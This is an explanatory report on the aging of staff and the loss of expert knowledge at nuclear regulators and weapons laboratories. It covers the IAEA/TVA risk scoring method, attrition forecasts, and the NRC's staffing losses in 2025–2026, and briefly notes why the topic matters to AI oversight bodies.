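# Workforce aging and knowledge retention in nuclear regulators and weapons laboratories

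## Why nuclear institutions depend on experts who are hard to replace

Nuclear regulators and weapons laboratories rely on the judgment of a fairly small number of specialists, and these institutions have to stay competent for longer than any one career lasts. A nuclear power plant can take more than 100 years to go from first design to the end of decommissioning, and the United States still fields warheads that its laboratories designed during the Cold War. Since the late 1990s, managers in both kinds of institution have seen many of their experienced staff reach retirement age within a few years of each other, while recruits need years of training before they can take over. Knowledge retention means forecasting departures, recording what people know, training successors and trying to check that the successors are good enough.

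### What regulators and weapons laboratories do

A nuclear regulator decides whether a company may build and run a nuclear facility, and then checks that the company runs it safely. The United States has the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Britain the Office for Nuclear Regulation, Canada the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, Japan the Nuclear Regulation Authority, and France the ASNR.

The NRC's licensing work shows why a nuclear regulator needs its own experts. A company that wants to build a reactor can apply for a combined license, which covers both construction and operation. Its application describes the plant's design, operation, site and environmental effects. NRC staff review the application, ask for more information where they need more detail, and decide whether the answers are sufficient. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for the US Congress, noted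 in *Human Capital* (2007) that deciding whether the answers are sufficient can take significant analytical expertise. The applicant usually knows the design better than anyone else. Once a plant is running, NRC inspectors check its operation; the agency oversaw 103 reactors at the time of the GAO study. The NRC also has a research office, with 208 staff in 2002, so that its reviewers need not depend wholly on the industry's calculations.

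A weapons laboratory designs nuclear weapons, and for as long as those weapons stay in service, its scientists must be able to vouch that they would work if used and would not go off by accident. In the United States, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosive, and Sandia engineers most of the other parts. Britain has the Atomic Weapons Establishment, France the military division of its atomic energy commission, Russia two institutes at Sarov and Snezhinsk, and China its Academy of Engineering Physics. The three American laboratories belong to a complex of eight sites with about 59,000 contractor employees, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), an audit of the agency that oversees them. The United States has held no explosive nuclear test since 1992, so the laboratories' scientists now rely on smaller experiments, computer simulation and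 old test data.

Weapons laboratories cannot hire fully trained weapons designers on the open market. McAlpine (2015), in *Los Alamos National Laboratory Human and Intellectual Capital for Sustaining Nuclear Deterrence*, identified three especially critical jobs: the physicist who designs the nuclear part of the weapon, the programmer who turns the physics into simulation code, and the systems engineer who fits some 6,000 components into a weapon that a factory can build. No American university awards a doctorate in weapons design, so Los Alamos hires people with new physics doctorates, who must be US citizens, and teaches them weapons design.

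Learning from senior staff takes years. The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), a panel that Congress created after the Cold War, found wide agreement that a weapons designer needs five or more years beside experienced seniors before working independently. This is the designer's time to qualify, meaning the time a recruit needs before being allowed to work unsupervised. The delay is milder in civil nuclear work. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, cited a staffing study by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in reporting that nuclear-specific training can add several years to an employee's development.

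### Explicit, tacit and critical knowledge

Replacing an expert takes years, even though nuclear regulators and weapons laboratories keep enormous archives. The usual explanation starts by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge.

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone can write down and a reader can use without having met the author. Examples include a reactor's operating procedures and equipment drawings.

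Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that people gain by practice and cannot fully put into words. Lecture slides from the ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, give the standard everyday examples of riding a bicycle and playing the piano. The IAEA's *Guide to Knowledge Management Strategies and Approaches in Nuclear Energy Organizations* (2022) gives a nuclear example, the ability to recognize illogical information. An experienced operator, for instance, might see that a set of instrument readings cannot all be right well before working out which one is wrong. Weapons designers rely on the same kind of judgment because, as McAlpine points out, the data from experiments and observation are always incomplete.

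The IAEA guide also has a category in between, implicit knowledge, which a person could write down but has not, such as the symptoms that come before a particular malfunction. In practice it is easy to mistake this for tacit knowledge because both are lost when the person retires, though only implicit knowledge could have been preserved in good notes.

Critical knowledge is knowledge whose loss would stop an organization from doing its essential work safely. In a nuclear plant, it includes the design basis, which is the range of conditions and events the designers planned for. Engineers who lose track of it cannot tell whether a proposed change to the plant is safe.

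Both of those examples could be written down, so critical knowledge is not always tacit. Knowledge that is both critical and tacit is the hardest to replace. For example, no document fully contains a senior designer's sense of whether an aging component still matters to a warhead's performance. The IAEA guide warns that a new employee may need several years of close work with the person who has such a skill to acquire it. The successor therefore has to start years before the expert leaves.

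No one knows how much of an institution's knowledge is tacit. The IAEA guide reports a consensus among knowledge management professionals that most of it is, and the ICTP slides put the figure at 90% of workplace knowledge, but it is hard to see how anyone would measure this. The argument for early succession depends only on some critical knowledge being tacit.

### How the staff came to grow old together

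If an organization hires at a steady rate and its people stay for 35 years, about 3% of them retire each year, and mid-career colleagues are always available to take over. If it instead hires nearly everyone within one decade and then almost stops, it loses hardly anyone to retirement for a long time and looks unusually stable. Then most of the staff retire within about a decade, and the organization has not hired the people who should have spent the previous fifteen years learning from them.

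Nuclear institutions came close to the second pattern. The industry built most of the world's present plants in the 1970s and 1980s and grew very little afterwards, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The slowdown was severe in the United States, where the construction applications that companies prepared for 2007 were the first since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Fewer students chose nuclear subjects. By the late 1990s and early 2000s, the first generation of nuclear professionals was leaving in large numbers, and many organizations began to treat the loss of knowledge as a problem in its own right. In letters to Congress, NRC chairman Richard Meserve described an aging staff and possible shortages of critical skills (NRC, 2001). He added that the number of people nationwide with the skills the agency needed was falling rapidly, and that universities were not replacing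 them.

The NRC's age profile from the following year, which GAO later published, shows what he was worried about.

| Age of NRC staff, 30 September 2002 | Employees | Share of 2,928 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 164 | 6% |
| 30 to 39 | 412 | 14% |
| 40 to 49 | 982 | 34% |
| 50 and over | 1,370 | 47% |

The agency had more than eight employees aged 50 or over for each one under 30. Length of service shows the missing generation more clearly. Only 274 people had been there for 6 to 10 years, against 1,059 for 11 to 20 years. That is roughly half as many per year of hiring, even though the longer-serving group had had more time to lose people.

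The weapons laboratories developed a similar age profile for a different reason. Their workload fell when the Cold War ended, and managers responded as businesses normally do, by cutting hiring and paying older workers to retire early. Between 1993 and 1996, the weapons divisions at Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers while more than 400 left. At Y-12, a production plant in Tennessee, the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise counted 60 hires into the weapons program and more than 1,200 departures. When the commission reported, over 34% of the weapons workforce was past 50, compared with slightly over 20% of the country's scientists and engineers. Among nuclear designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, more than 60% were between 50 and 65.

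The decade-long pause in hiring also made it harder to start hiring again. When the commissioners visited campuses, they found that most engineering undergraduates did not know about laboratories that had once recruited there successfully.

The age imbalance is also slow to correct. The NRC hired 371 people in fiscal year 2006, and its share of staff under 30 rose from 6% in 2002 to 9% in 2006. The share aged 50 or over stayed at 47% because staff in their forties were turning 50. NRC planners expected the retirement-eligible share of staff (those entitled to retire now on a pension, whether or not they intend to) to rise from 16% to about 33% by 2010. The increase in young staff did not last. MeriTalk reported that Kristine Svinicki, who chaired the agency about a decade later, told senators that barely 2% of its workforce was under 30. One senator said headcount had fallen 23% since 2010.

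### Too few people, the wrong skills, and skills nobody practices

The term "nuclear brain drain" covers three losses that writers tend to conflate. They often occur together, but an organization can suffer one without the others, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The simplest problem is having too few people. It comes from attrition, which includes every departure, whether by retirement, resignation, transfer, dismissal or death, so age is only one cause. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told a Senate committee in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and added 59, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). At the Department of Energy's office for cleaning up old nuclear sites, 409 people left in 2025, 312 of them by accepting a resignation offer from the White House. Almost half of the 409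 held posts the office considered mission-critical, the American Nuclear Society reported in *GAO* (2026). A program built around expected retirement dates would have missed most of those departures.

Nuclear institutions can find it hard to determine how many staff they need. In 2023 and 2024, the agency in charge of the weapons laboratories asked its sites how many extra scientific staff they would need over the next 20 years. Its officials considered the answers unreliable and, as of a July 2026 GAO report, had no plans for further analysis.

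An institution may also have enough people but not the right skills. The NRC grew between 2002 and 2006 and closed several gaps in critical skills during 2006. It then identified many more for 2007, because reviewing a wave of new reactor applications required different expertise from overseeing old plants. GAO (2026) still lists having enough knowledgeable staff to license advanced reactors among the NRC's priorities.

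Part of this loss is obsolescence, which happens when changes in technology leave a person with skills that are no longer much use. In nuclear power, obsolescence is usually partial. When a plant owner installs digital controls in a decades-old reactor, the engineers need to understand both the new system and the old design it has to fit. An earlier IAEA guide accordingly set the industry the tasks of maintaining existing skills for more than fifty years and developing new ones in decommissioning and waste management.

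Institutions can also lose skills that nobody practices any more. This is the clearest case of forgetting, which means losing a still-useful skill through departures or lack of practice. Some countries once built large nuclear plants very well, then went a long time without building any. The IAEA guide describes many of the specialized construction skills as lost, and as slow and expensive to re-establish. Filling vacancies does not solve this, because a new recruit has no project to learn on and may have no one to learn from.

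Nuclear testing is the clearest example. In 2015 about 40% of Los Alamos staff in the jobs McAlpine studied had more than 26 years of experience, which made them among the last people to have contributed to a test. Someone who joined at 25 in the final year of testing is now about 59. *Losing the Nuclear Edge*, a post from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), claims that the test veterans are retiring with nobody to take over their knowledge, but it gives no figures. McAlpine, who had the laboratory's personnel data, expected no mass exodus and treated the veterans as teachers who were still available. But even if every veteran trains a successor, the successors will have no direct experience of testing.

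### Why AI comes into it

An AI custodian is a public or independent body that watches advanced AI for catastrophic risk over a long period. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is an early candidate. People who expect AI risk to need managing for decades look to nuclear institutions because few other government bodies have had to keep a small group of experts able to judge a catastrophic technology through several generations of staff. Los Alamos has done this since 1943 and the NRC since 1975. The precedent is imperfect because the most advanced AI systems, and the knowledge needed to judge them, change within a few years or less. A custodian could therefore have the wrong skills long before its first employees are old enough to retire.

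## Forecasting who will leave and what knowledge goes with them

If a successor needs several years of training, the organization has to predict the expert's departure that far ahead. The method the IAEA recommends for this began at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), an American electricity company, and the IAEA adopted it in its nuclear knowledge program.

### What the IAEA offers, and whether it works

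The program grew out of a resolution that the IAEA's member states passed at their 2002 conference. In 2006 the agency published *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations*, a 31-page guide for managers at operating companies. A longer version, *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (NG-T-6.11), followed in 2017.

Besides writing guides, the agency runs one-week schools for young professionals whose jobs involve managing knowledge. It holds some of them with the ICTP in Trieste. The October 2025 school there closed with an exam, group presentations and certificates, according to its timetable (ICTP, 2025). Texas A&M University hosted a school in November 2026. The agency also sends advisory missions, including one to the company preparing Poland's nuclear power program. Its INIS database, a collection of nuclear reports and papers, dates from 1970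 and is much older than the rest of the program.

The IAEA (2024) reported that the schools had trained 1,139 people by February 2024. That figure does not measure whether the training reduces knowledge loss at the graduates' employers.

The main attempt to measure how knowledge management affects nuclear plant performance is a 2010 survey that the IAEA published as *The Impact of Knowledge Management Practices on NPP Organizational Performance*. Senior operations managers at 124 of the world's 204 nuclear power station organizations rated their own stations on support for practices such as training and retention planning, on how well they kept and used knowledge, and on overall effectiveness. Stations that scored high on the practices also tended to score high on effectiveness. With the other knowledge processes held constant, a station rated one point higher for retaining knowledge was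 rated about 0.36 points higher for effectiveness. Stations with better training and personnel practices also tended to retain knowledge better, but information technology had no detectable additional association with retention.

This is weak evidence that the practices work. The same managers supplied both sets of ratings, so anyone who thought well of their station would probably have scored it high on both, and the correlation would appear even if the practices did nothing. A well-run station may also have more time for knowledge management. The stations that replied had slightly better operating records than those that did not, and none of the respondents was a regulator. The IAEA acknowledged most of these limits but concluded that the survey gave "clear evidence" of measurable benefits, which seems too strong. Nobody appears to have compared similar nuclear organizations with and without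 such a program.

### How TVA scored its posts

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federal company that supplies electricity across seven states and runs three nuclear plants. Between 1980 and 2006 it shrank from 53,000 employees to fewer than 13,400, partly by paying people to retire early, and it hired very few entry-level workers. By the late 1990s about a third of its staff could retire within five years.

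In 1999, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) asked its employees when they planned to retire. Answering was voluntary, and about 80% did so, according to *Knowledge Retention*, TVA's own account of the method. Planners assumed everyone else would retire at 56.

The core of the knowledge loss risk assessment is a pair of scores for each post, both from 1 to 5, which are multiplied to give the post's total risk. The retirement date determines the first score, and the employee's manager sets the second based on how hard the person would be to replace. The IAEA adopted this method but usefully broadened the date score to cover any expected departure, including a transfer or resignation, whereas TVA's covered only retirement. The scales below come from NG-T-6.11.

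| Score | Expected departure | Difficulty of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This year or next | Critical, unique and undocumented knowledge; 3 to 5 years of training; no replacement ready |
| 4 | Third year from now | Critical knowledge, partly documented or partly shared with other sites; 2 to 4 years of training |
| 3 | Fourth year | Important knowledge that is documented or that colleagues share; 1 to 2 years |
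| 2 | Fifth year | Knowledge covered by current procedures, or not critical; under 1 year |
| 1 | Sixth year or later | Common skills that outside recruits already have |

The total decides what managers must do.

| Total | Priority band | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 25 | High priority | Act immediately: a replacement plan with due dates, a plan for retaining the knowledge, specific training, and time for a successor to shadow the expert |
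| 16 to 19 | Priority | A staffing plan that settles how and when to replace the person |
| 10 to 15 | High importance | Look ahead to how the post will be filled, for example through college recruiting or a simpler work process |
| 1 to 9 | Important | Note what the post does and decide whether it needs a replacement |

Three invented posts at a regulator illustrate the scoring. The only specialist in how reactor buildings respond to earthquakes retires next spring, has written little down and would take four years to replace. She scores 5 × 5 = 25, so her manager has to act now. A licensing project manager is also leaving this year, but he follows written procedures that a recruit could learn in a few months. He scores 5 × 2 = 10, which calls for some thought about recruitment. A 50-year-old analyst is the only person who understands the computer code the regulator uses to check how fuel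 behaves in an accident. She expects to stay for ten years, so she scores 1 × 5 = 5, which falls in the bottom band.

The analyst's score looks wrong. If she takes a job in industry this summer, her total will jump from 5 to 25 before anyone has begun to learn from her. The method can also give late warnings when people leave on schedule, because the date score ignores how long it takes to train a successor. Someone with unique knowledge who will leave in the fourth year from now scores 3 × 5 = 15, which is below the bands that require a plan, even though a successor who needs five years should already have started. A more direct method would subtract the successor's time to qualify from the time the expert has left. A negative result would mean that the organization is already behind.

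The IAEA partly corrects this by separately telling managers to write a retention plan for anyone who scores 5 for difficulty, whatever the total. *Case Study on Knowledge Loss Risk Assessment*, a lecture given at Trieste by the IAEA's Andrey Kosilov (Kosilov, 2011), shows the spread of TVA's scores for 2007. Of about 11,800 posts, only 12 scored 20 or more. The IAEA's rule would have called for plans for the 48 posts with a difficulty score of 5, including 30 that were in the bottom band because TVA expected their holders to stay for roughly six years or longer.

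### Posts that managers overrate, and posts they leave out

The difficulty score is one manager's opinion, and managers tend to give high scores to their best people. TVA's account describes "Ron", a systems engineer whom plant managers dreaded losing. When planners looked more closely, they found two or three other engineers who knew each of his systems nearly as well. The IAEA therefore advises a plant's senior managers to review the scores together and lower those that reflect good performance rather than rare knowledge. TVA's personnel staff concluded from their early assessments that less knowledge was at risk than they had thought.

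Omissions are harder to catch. Auditors found large gaps in TVA's planning, even though TVA had a reputation as a model for this kind of work. In 2006 it listed 41 high-priority posts, 23 of them in its nuclear division. The divisions responsible for the other 18 had sent headquarters no information about how they were retaining the knowledge, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Review of TVA's Succession Planning* (2006). The office's *Review of TVA's Succession Planning* (2013) found that TVA still had no official definition of a mission-critical post, and that hard-to-fill posts could be buried deep in the organization.

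The 2013 auditors also found successor lists that included qualified people who were unwilling or unable to move to the job. One former executive objected to his named successor, who had never managed anyone or worked in any of the executive's areas. TVA was counting key posts that had no successor ready, and some of its personnel advisers worried that managers would add names just to lower the count.

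Scoring the current staff also cannot reveal a skill that nobody on the staff has. NG-T-6.11 addresses this by having managers list the skills that each process requires, count the people who have each skill, and subtract those about to leave. In the guide's worked example, a unit that runs a training simulator needs three people competent in instrumentation and control and has none.

### A forecast for 1,000 people

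Managers need a forecast of the whole workforce to work out how many people to recruit, because post-by-post scores do not show this. A simple forecast takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

Suppose an organization starts with 1,000 qualified people, of whom 300 are eligible to retire. Each year 20% of the eligible group retires and 3% of everyone else resigns. Then 30 more people become eligible, and 50 recruits join, each needing two years to qualify. In the first year 60 people retire (20% of 300), 21 resign (3% of 700) and 50 join, which leaves 969 staff. The eligible group is now 300 − 60 + 30 = 270, so 54 people retire in the second year. The right-hand half of the table repeats the calculation with 40% of the eligible group retiring each year.

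| End of year | Retired that year (20%) | Total staff | Qualified staff | Retired that year (40%) | Total staff | Qualified staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 969 | 919 | 120 | 909 | 859 |
| 2 | 54 | 944 | 846 | 84 | 854 | 756 |
| 3 | 49 | 924 | 825 | 62 | 821 | 722 |
| 4 | 45 | 908 | 809 | 49 | 800 | 702 |
| 5 | 42 | 894 | 796 | 42 | 788 | 689 |

At the 20% rate, headcount falls by 11% over five years but the number of qualified people falls by 20%, so a manager who tracks only headcount will miss about half of the loss. However many people the organization hires, it will have 846 qualified people at the end of the second year, because none of the recruits will have finished training.

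Doubling the retirement rate raises retirements over five years from about 251 to 358, which is less than double because the pool of eligible staff shrinks faster. By the fifth year, the same number retire at either rate. Nearly all the extra losses come early, before recruits can make up for them, and the later fall in retirements could easily be mistaken for a recovery.

The time to qualify matters at least as much as the retirement rate. If the job takes more than five years to learn, the organization ends the period with 659 qualified people at the lower retirement rate, fewer than the 689 it would have with two-year training and twice that rate.

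The forecast treats people as interchangeable, so it can't be used to predict whether the earthquake specialist is among the 796. It also leaves out how much work there will be, which can be the least certain part of a real forecast. NG-T-6.11 cites a Los Alamos team that used a model to estimate that American nuclear plants would have to hire 63,000 operating staff by 2030, including 44,000 to replace retirees. The team assumed that the country would build enough reactors to keep nuclear power's share of the market, but American companies have since finished only a handful.

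### Eligible staff do not leave on schedule

Both halves of the table start with the same 300 eligible people, but after two years they differ by 90 qualified staff. Planners therefore can't predict much from eligibility until they know how soon people retire after becoming eligible, and employees' own estimates are unreliable. Of the TVA employees who retired in fiscal year 2005, 64% left before the date they had given or planners had assumed. TVA's personnel staff told its Office of the Inspector General that some employees were uneasy about how managers would use the dates, and that many did not understand their pensions.

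TVA later replaced the self-reported dates with a statistical model. By 2013 the model had been in use for a year, and TVA reported that it was 92% accurate in predicting overall attrition. Such predictions help decide how many people to recruit. They are much less useful for scoring posts, which depends on when a particular expert will leave, and TVA was still working on predictions for individuals.

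Careful planning may still have helped. Kosilov reported that TVA's nuclear division had 74% staff turnover in the decade after 1999, a period in which it also brought a sixth reactor back into service. There is no similar company without the method to compare it with, so ordinary recruiting and training could equally explain this.

### When a third of the staff leave in one year

Any model fitted to past departures assumes that the next few years will resemble the last few. That assumption failed at the Department of Energy's cleanup office, whose federal employees oversee the contractors who deal with radioactive waste from weapons production. Congress's auditor, GAO, reported that 10.6% of these employees left in fiscal year 2023. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2024) counted 263 vacant posts and warned that 44% of the staff would be eligible to retire by 2030.

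After the White House resignation offer of 2025, roughly a third of the staff left in twelve months. Even with the retirement rate doubled, the table shows a loss of at most 14% of the workforce in any one year, including resignations. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) reports that the office had 856 people, down from 1,272 two years earlier, and a vacancy rate of 45%. Fourteen nuclear engineers left during the year and 19 remained, 8 of whom will be eligible to retire by 2030.

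The share of staff who would be eligible to retire by 2030, a standard warning sign, fell from 44% to 35% just after the office lost hundreds of people. A planner who tracked only that figure would have thought the aging problem had eased.

The cuts also reached the people who might have become successors. Cary's *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff* reports that federal staff at Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington state, fell from 305 to 209 in a year. Those counts imply a loss closer to 31%. Seventy-three people took the resignation offer. Others lost their jobs automatically because they were still on probation, which lasts three years for some posts. A hiring freeze limited how many vacancies managers could fill.

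Replacing them will be slow. Barber (2026) reports in *Environmental Management brain drain grew worse in 2025, GAO finds* that a federal project director at Hanford can need up to 10 years to qualify for certain projects, so a beginner who starts in 2026 might not be ready until 2036. Officials there told GAO that someone with two to five years at the site can still count as a "new hire". Many other posts take a year or more, so part of the gap could close sooner if the office can recruit. It planned to hire about 174 people in fiscal year 2026, fewer than half the number who left the year before. Hanford had 175 open positions and a hiring target of 22.

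The effects on safety are not yet clear. Even before 2025, the Energy Department had attributed delays, cost overruns and workplace accidents to understaffing in its assessments. In December 2025, 59 posts that officials considered especially important to safety were vacant, and the officials told GAO that overwork and burnout made them worry about safe operation. They also said that no work had stopped for lack of staff. The office had kept the cleanup moving by bringing in support contractors and passing some tasks to the companies that run the sites, even though federal staff are there to oversee those companies.

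The vacancy rate may soon fall without much hiring. It is calculated from the 1,515 employees the office said in 2023 that it needed, but the office now proposes 950, the American Nuclear Society reported. With its present 856 employees, the office would have a vacancy rate of about 10% under the proposal. As of March 2026, officials had no plans to change the workload to match the lower staffing target.

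## Retirement waves at national nuclear regulators

NRC managers had been warning of a retirement wave since 2001, but the agency lost staff at a fairly steady rate for two decades. Jennifer Golder, the agency's chief human capital officer, told commissioners at the NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026) that attrition averaged about 7% a year and reached 10% in only four or five of the last twenty years. Attrition then jumped to 12.4% in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), when the White House offered federal employees deferred resignation, ordered them back to the office and froze most hiring. The NRC's losses therefore reflect both aging and policy, and the two are hard to separate.

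### Who left the NRC

The slides for that meeting, the NRC's *Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Briefing* (2026), show departures by calendar year, with permanent and temporary staff combined.

| Reason for leaving | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 4 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement | 117 | 195 | 144 |
| Resignation | 57 | 160 | 31 |
| Transfer to another employer in government | 55 | 9 | 2 |
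| Dismissal or end of appointment | 14 | 22 | 5 |
| Death | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 249 | 387 | 182 |

Departures rose by 138 between 2024 and 2025. Resignations rose by 103 and retirements by 78, while transfers fell by 46, probably because other agencies had also frozen hiring. The larger rise in resignations is not what one would expect if aging alone were driving departures.

Retirements made up 79% of the departures in early 2026, but the timing of the resignation program inflates the total for those months. About 113 people took the offer, and NRC's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* reports that 90 of them left after September 2025. Golder explained that most of the program's departures appear in the count for early January. So up to half of the 182 people in the last column had decided in 2025 to leave.

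Commissioner Crowell reported to the Senate that the NRC had 510 departures and 59 arrivals from 1 January 2025 to 19 April 2026, counting only permanent staff. Of those who left, 67% retired. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, reports a net loss of about 500 staff from July 2024 through June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. GAO's figure does not simply update Crowell's, because its two-year period begins when the NRC was still hiring normally.

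Golder said many of those who left had long service and deep knowledge. A group of senior leaders also retired or moved to industry, leaving what she called a "knowledge vacuum" that put heavy pressure on teams and supervisors.

### How much was aging and how much was policy

The NRC budget document gives a longer run of figures by fiscal year.

| Fiscal year | Attrition | Retired | Resigned | Transferred | Joined | Net change |
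|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6.8% | 119 | 23 | 44 | 107 | −82 |
| 2021 | 6.7% | 115 | 21 | 34 | 133 | −48 |
| 2022 | 9.4% | 157 | 47 | 46 | 209 | −44 |
| 2023 | 7.4% | 117 | 31 | 47 | 280 | +82 |
| 2024 | 7.6% | 124 | 30 | 49 | 279 | +68 |
| 2025 | 12.4% | 179 | 127 | 22 | 105 | −230 |

Before 2025, between 115 and 157 NRC employees retired each year. The number was high in 2022 because some staff had put off retirement during the pandemic. The NRC loses roughly this many people to aging in an ordinary year, and in 2023 and 2024 it hired more than enough to replace them.

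At the ordinary annual attrition rate of 7%, the NRC, which had about 2,750 staff, would have lost roughly 250 people over the 16 months to April 2026. It lost 510, about 260 more. The resignation program accounts for at most 112 of those extra departures, since some of the people who took the offer would have left anyway. The program therefore does not explain around 150 or more of them.

Golder said that the main reasons departing staff gave in exit surveys were telework flexibility, stress and pay, and that these had been consistent through 2025. The return-to-office order directly affected telework. The causes of stress are harder to trace, but a 2025 executive order required the NRC to reorganize and to rewrite its regulations on short deadlines, and for about a year staff did not know where they would be placed. Mike King, the agency's top career manager, called that uncertainty a major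 source of anxiety. The reorganization was due to take effect in June 2026. Golder said the agency had already been moving toward it under an earlier law, so the White House did not cause all of the upheaval.

Age and policy are hardest to separate in retirements. Between January 2025 and early April 2026, 339 NRC employees retired, about 12% of the workforce. A resignation offer does not make a 40-year-old eligible for a pension, so the NRC could lose this many people to retirement only because many were already at or near retirement age. Unless some retirees left on special early terms, 12% is a reasonable minimum for the share of staff who were or became eligible. The true share must have been higher, because some eligible employees stayed. NRC's *Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2024) charted how many years staff had stayed past eligibility. Employees who are already eligible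 can retire within weeks, and an order to return to the office may be enough to prompt them.

The hiring freeze mattered nearly as much as the extra departures. The NRC hired about 200 people a year from 2020 to 2024. At that rate it would have hired about 260 over 16 months, but it hired 59. The two counts may treat temporary staff differently, but the shortfall is around 200 people. At the NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* in June 2025, Golder reported that 105 people had joined since the start of the fiscal year. The full-year total was also 105, so apparently nobody joined over the summer. The government's personnel office lifted the freeze for the NRC in January 2026.

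The NRC would have had a staffing problem even without the 2025 policies, though the problem would have grown much more slowly. The agency fell from first in the "Best Places to Work" list of federal agencies in 2010 to 23rd by 2023, according to its 2024 slides. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2023) found that the agency was struggling to hire and keep the staff it needed to license advanced reactors.

The staff reductions and reorganization also interrupted succession planning, which might have eased the disruption. King told commissioners in May 2026 that the NRC had done no detailed succession planning for about 18 months because managers were busy with these changes. He planned to restart it by the end of September. Instead of planned handovers, supervisors received toolkits for quickly collecting information from people who were about to leave.

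Golder expects attrition in 2026 to be similar to 2025 and then to fall back to 7% or 8%. The NRC's recent forecasts have been too low. In June 2025, with less than four months of the fiscal year left, the NRC's *Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Briefing* (2025) projected 291 departures for the year, but 335 people left. The NRC projected 180 retirements for fiscal year 2026, but 144 people retired in about the first three months of calendar 2026.

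### The ADVANCE Act powers

Before the surge began, Congress had given the NRC new ways to recruit and keep staff. Under the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, a law meant to speed up the licensing of new reactors, the agency can appoint qualified people without the usual federal competition (direct hire), depart from the normal pay scale for certain posts, and pay bonuses to new recruits and strong performers.

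By July 2026, two years after the law passed, the NRC had paid $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people, or about $18,600 each. GAO found that it had not used the other two powers.

The NRC reported to Congress that the gap between federal and private pay widens as people gain experience, specialize and acquire marketable skills. It therefore recruits fairly well at entry level and spends heavily on training, but struggles to keep people as they near their peak market value. In effect, the public pays to train specialists for the companies the NRC regulates. Ordinary retention payments help only up to a point. King said that for some senior staff the payments were reaching legal limits on total pay, which might take further legislation to change.

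The NRC has given somewhat different reasons for not using the hiring and pay powers. In its April 2026 budget document, it told Congress that it had "not needed" them because it expected a reorganization and further efficiencies, was doing little hiring, and could use older authorities when it did hire. Officials told GAO that the agency also had to complete a workforce inventory first, using a new planning tool meant to match employees' skills to the work ahead. The NRC has postponed the tool several times and now expects to finish it in the last three months of 2026.

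The same budget document lists staff the NRC already knew it was short of: mechanical engineers, senior risk and reliability engineers, radiation protection specialists, emergency preparedness inspectors, senior executives, and the resident inspectors who work full-time at power plants. Waiting makes some sense, since an agency that grants special salaries just before a reorganization could pay extra for posts it is about to abolish, but it is hard to see why recruiting a resident inspector had to wait for a complete inventory. In May 2026, managers described plans for direct-hire notices for resident inspectors and 11 other technical roles. GAO found the ADVANCE Act power still unused in July, so any such hiring up to then must have relied on other legal authority.

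GAO recommended that the NRC address both the unfinished tool and the unused flexibility. It also found that the agency had a plan for using the powers but no metrics to tell whether they improved hiring or retention. GAO had noted a similar problem in 2023, when the NRC was offering recruitment and retention incentives without evaluating whether they prevented staffing gaps, and had recommended that the agency do that evaluation. NRC officials and most of the outside stakeholders GAO interviewed thought the new powers would help but were unsure they would be enough.

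### Faster hiring, but few recruits

The NRC had been slow to hire for years. It took an average of 159 days to hire someone in 2023 and 137 days in 2024, against a federal target of 80. After an internal review, managers set time limits for each step, automated some of the screening and dropped rating panels. By May 2026 the average had fallen to 53 days.

That is a large improvement, though two things may make it look larger than it was. The 53-day figure covers outside candidates only until they accept the job, and it is unclear whether the earlier averages stopped there. The agency was also filling very few posts, so its personnel staff had fewer cases to handle. The spring 2026 recruitment round was a better test. Commissioner Douglas Weaver told senators that the NRC wanted about 80 people, mostly from outside the agency.

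The main entry route for beginners is the Nuclear Regulatory Apprenticeship Network, an 18-month program with three months of classes and three five-month placements. Its first three cohorts, which started in 2020, 2022 and 2024, produced 23, 25 and 23 graduates. The agency planned to take 30 apprentices in July 2026 and to recruit every year after that. Thirty people would replace between a fifth and a quarter of those who retired in an average recent year, and the 2026 group will not reach permanent posts until about the start of 2028. When Weaver asked how many graduates of earlier cohorts had stayed, the managers at the briefing did not have the figure with them, but they said the agency had analyzed the question and promised to send him the results.

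The proposed budget for fiscal year 2027 would cut the NRC's funding by 8.1% and its workforce by 7%, or 196 full-time posts, according to FedScoop. That implies funding for about 2,600 posts. If the NRC had around 2,800 employees in 2024 and has since lost 500, it now has roughly 2,300. On that estimate, it could still hire steadily for a year or two within the smaller budget, though the cut would make it harder to rebuild the old headcount if that became necessary.

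### Do faster reviews show that the NRC still has the skills?

Commissioners disagree about the consequences, and several stated their positions in May 2026 at the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Hearing to Examine the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Proposed Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

Crowell said the NRC had met its ambitious deadlines while handling applications more or less one at a time. He worried that when several companies apply at once with different technologies, every review will need the same few specialists, and he doubted that the agency would have the right skills for some of the new designs. Commissioner Matthew Marzano, a former reactor operator, was more concerned that staff would make mistakes, which in his experience are more common when people have to hurry through complicated, interconnected tasks. He had told his colleagues the week before that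 the workforce was the smallest in well over a decade, and that the trend was "untenable".

Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, replied that the agency was dropping work that added little to safety. He wanted it to "do less with less". Weaver similarly argued that reviewers now concentrate on the plant features that most affect risk, so a smaller staff can reach equally good decisions.

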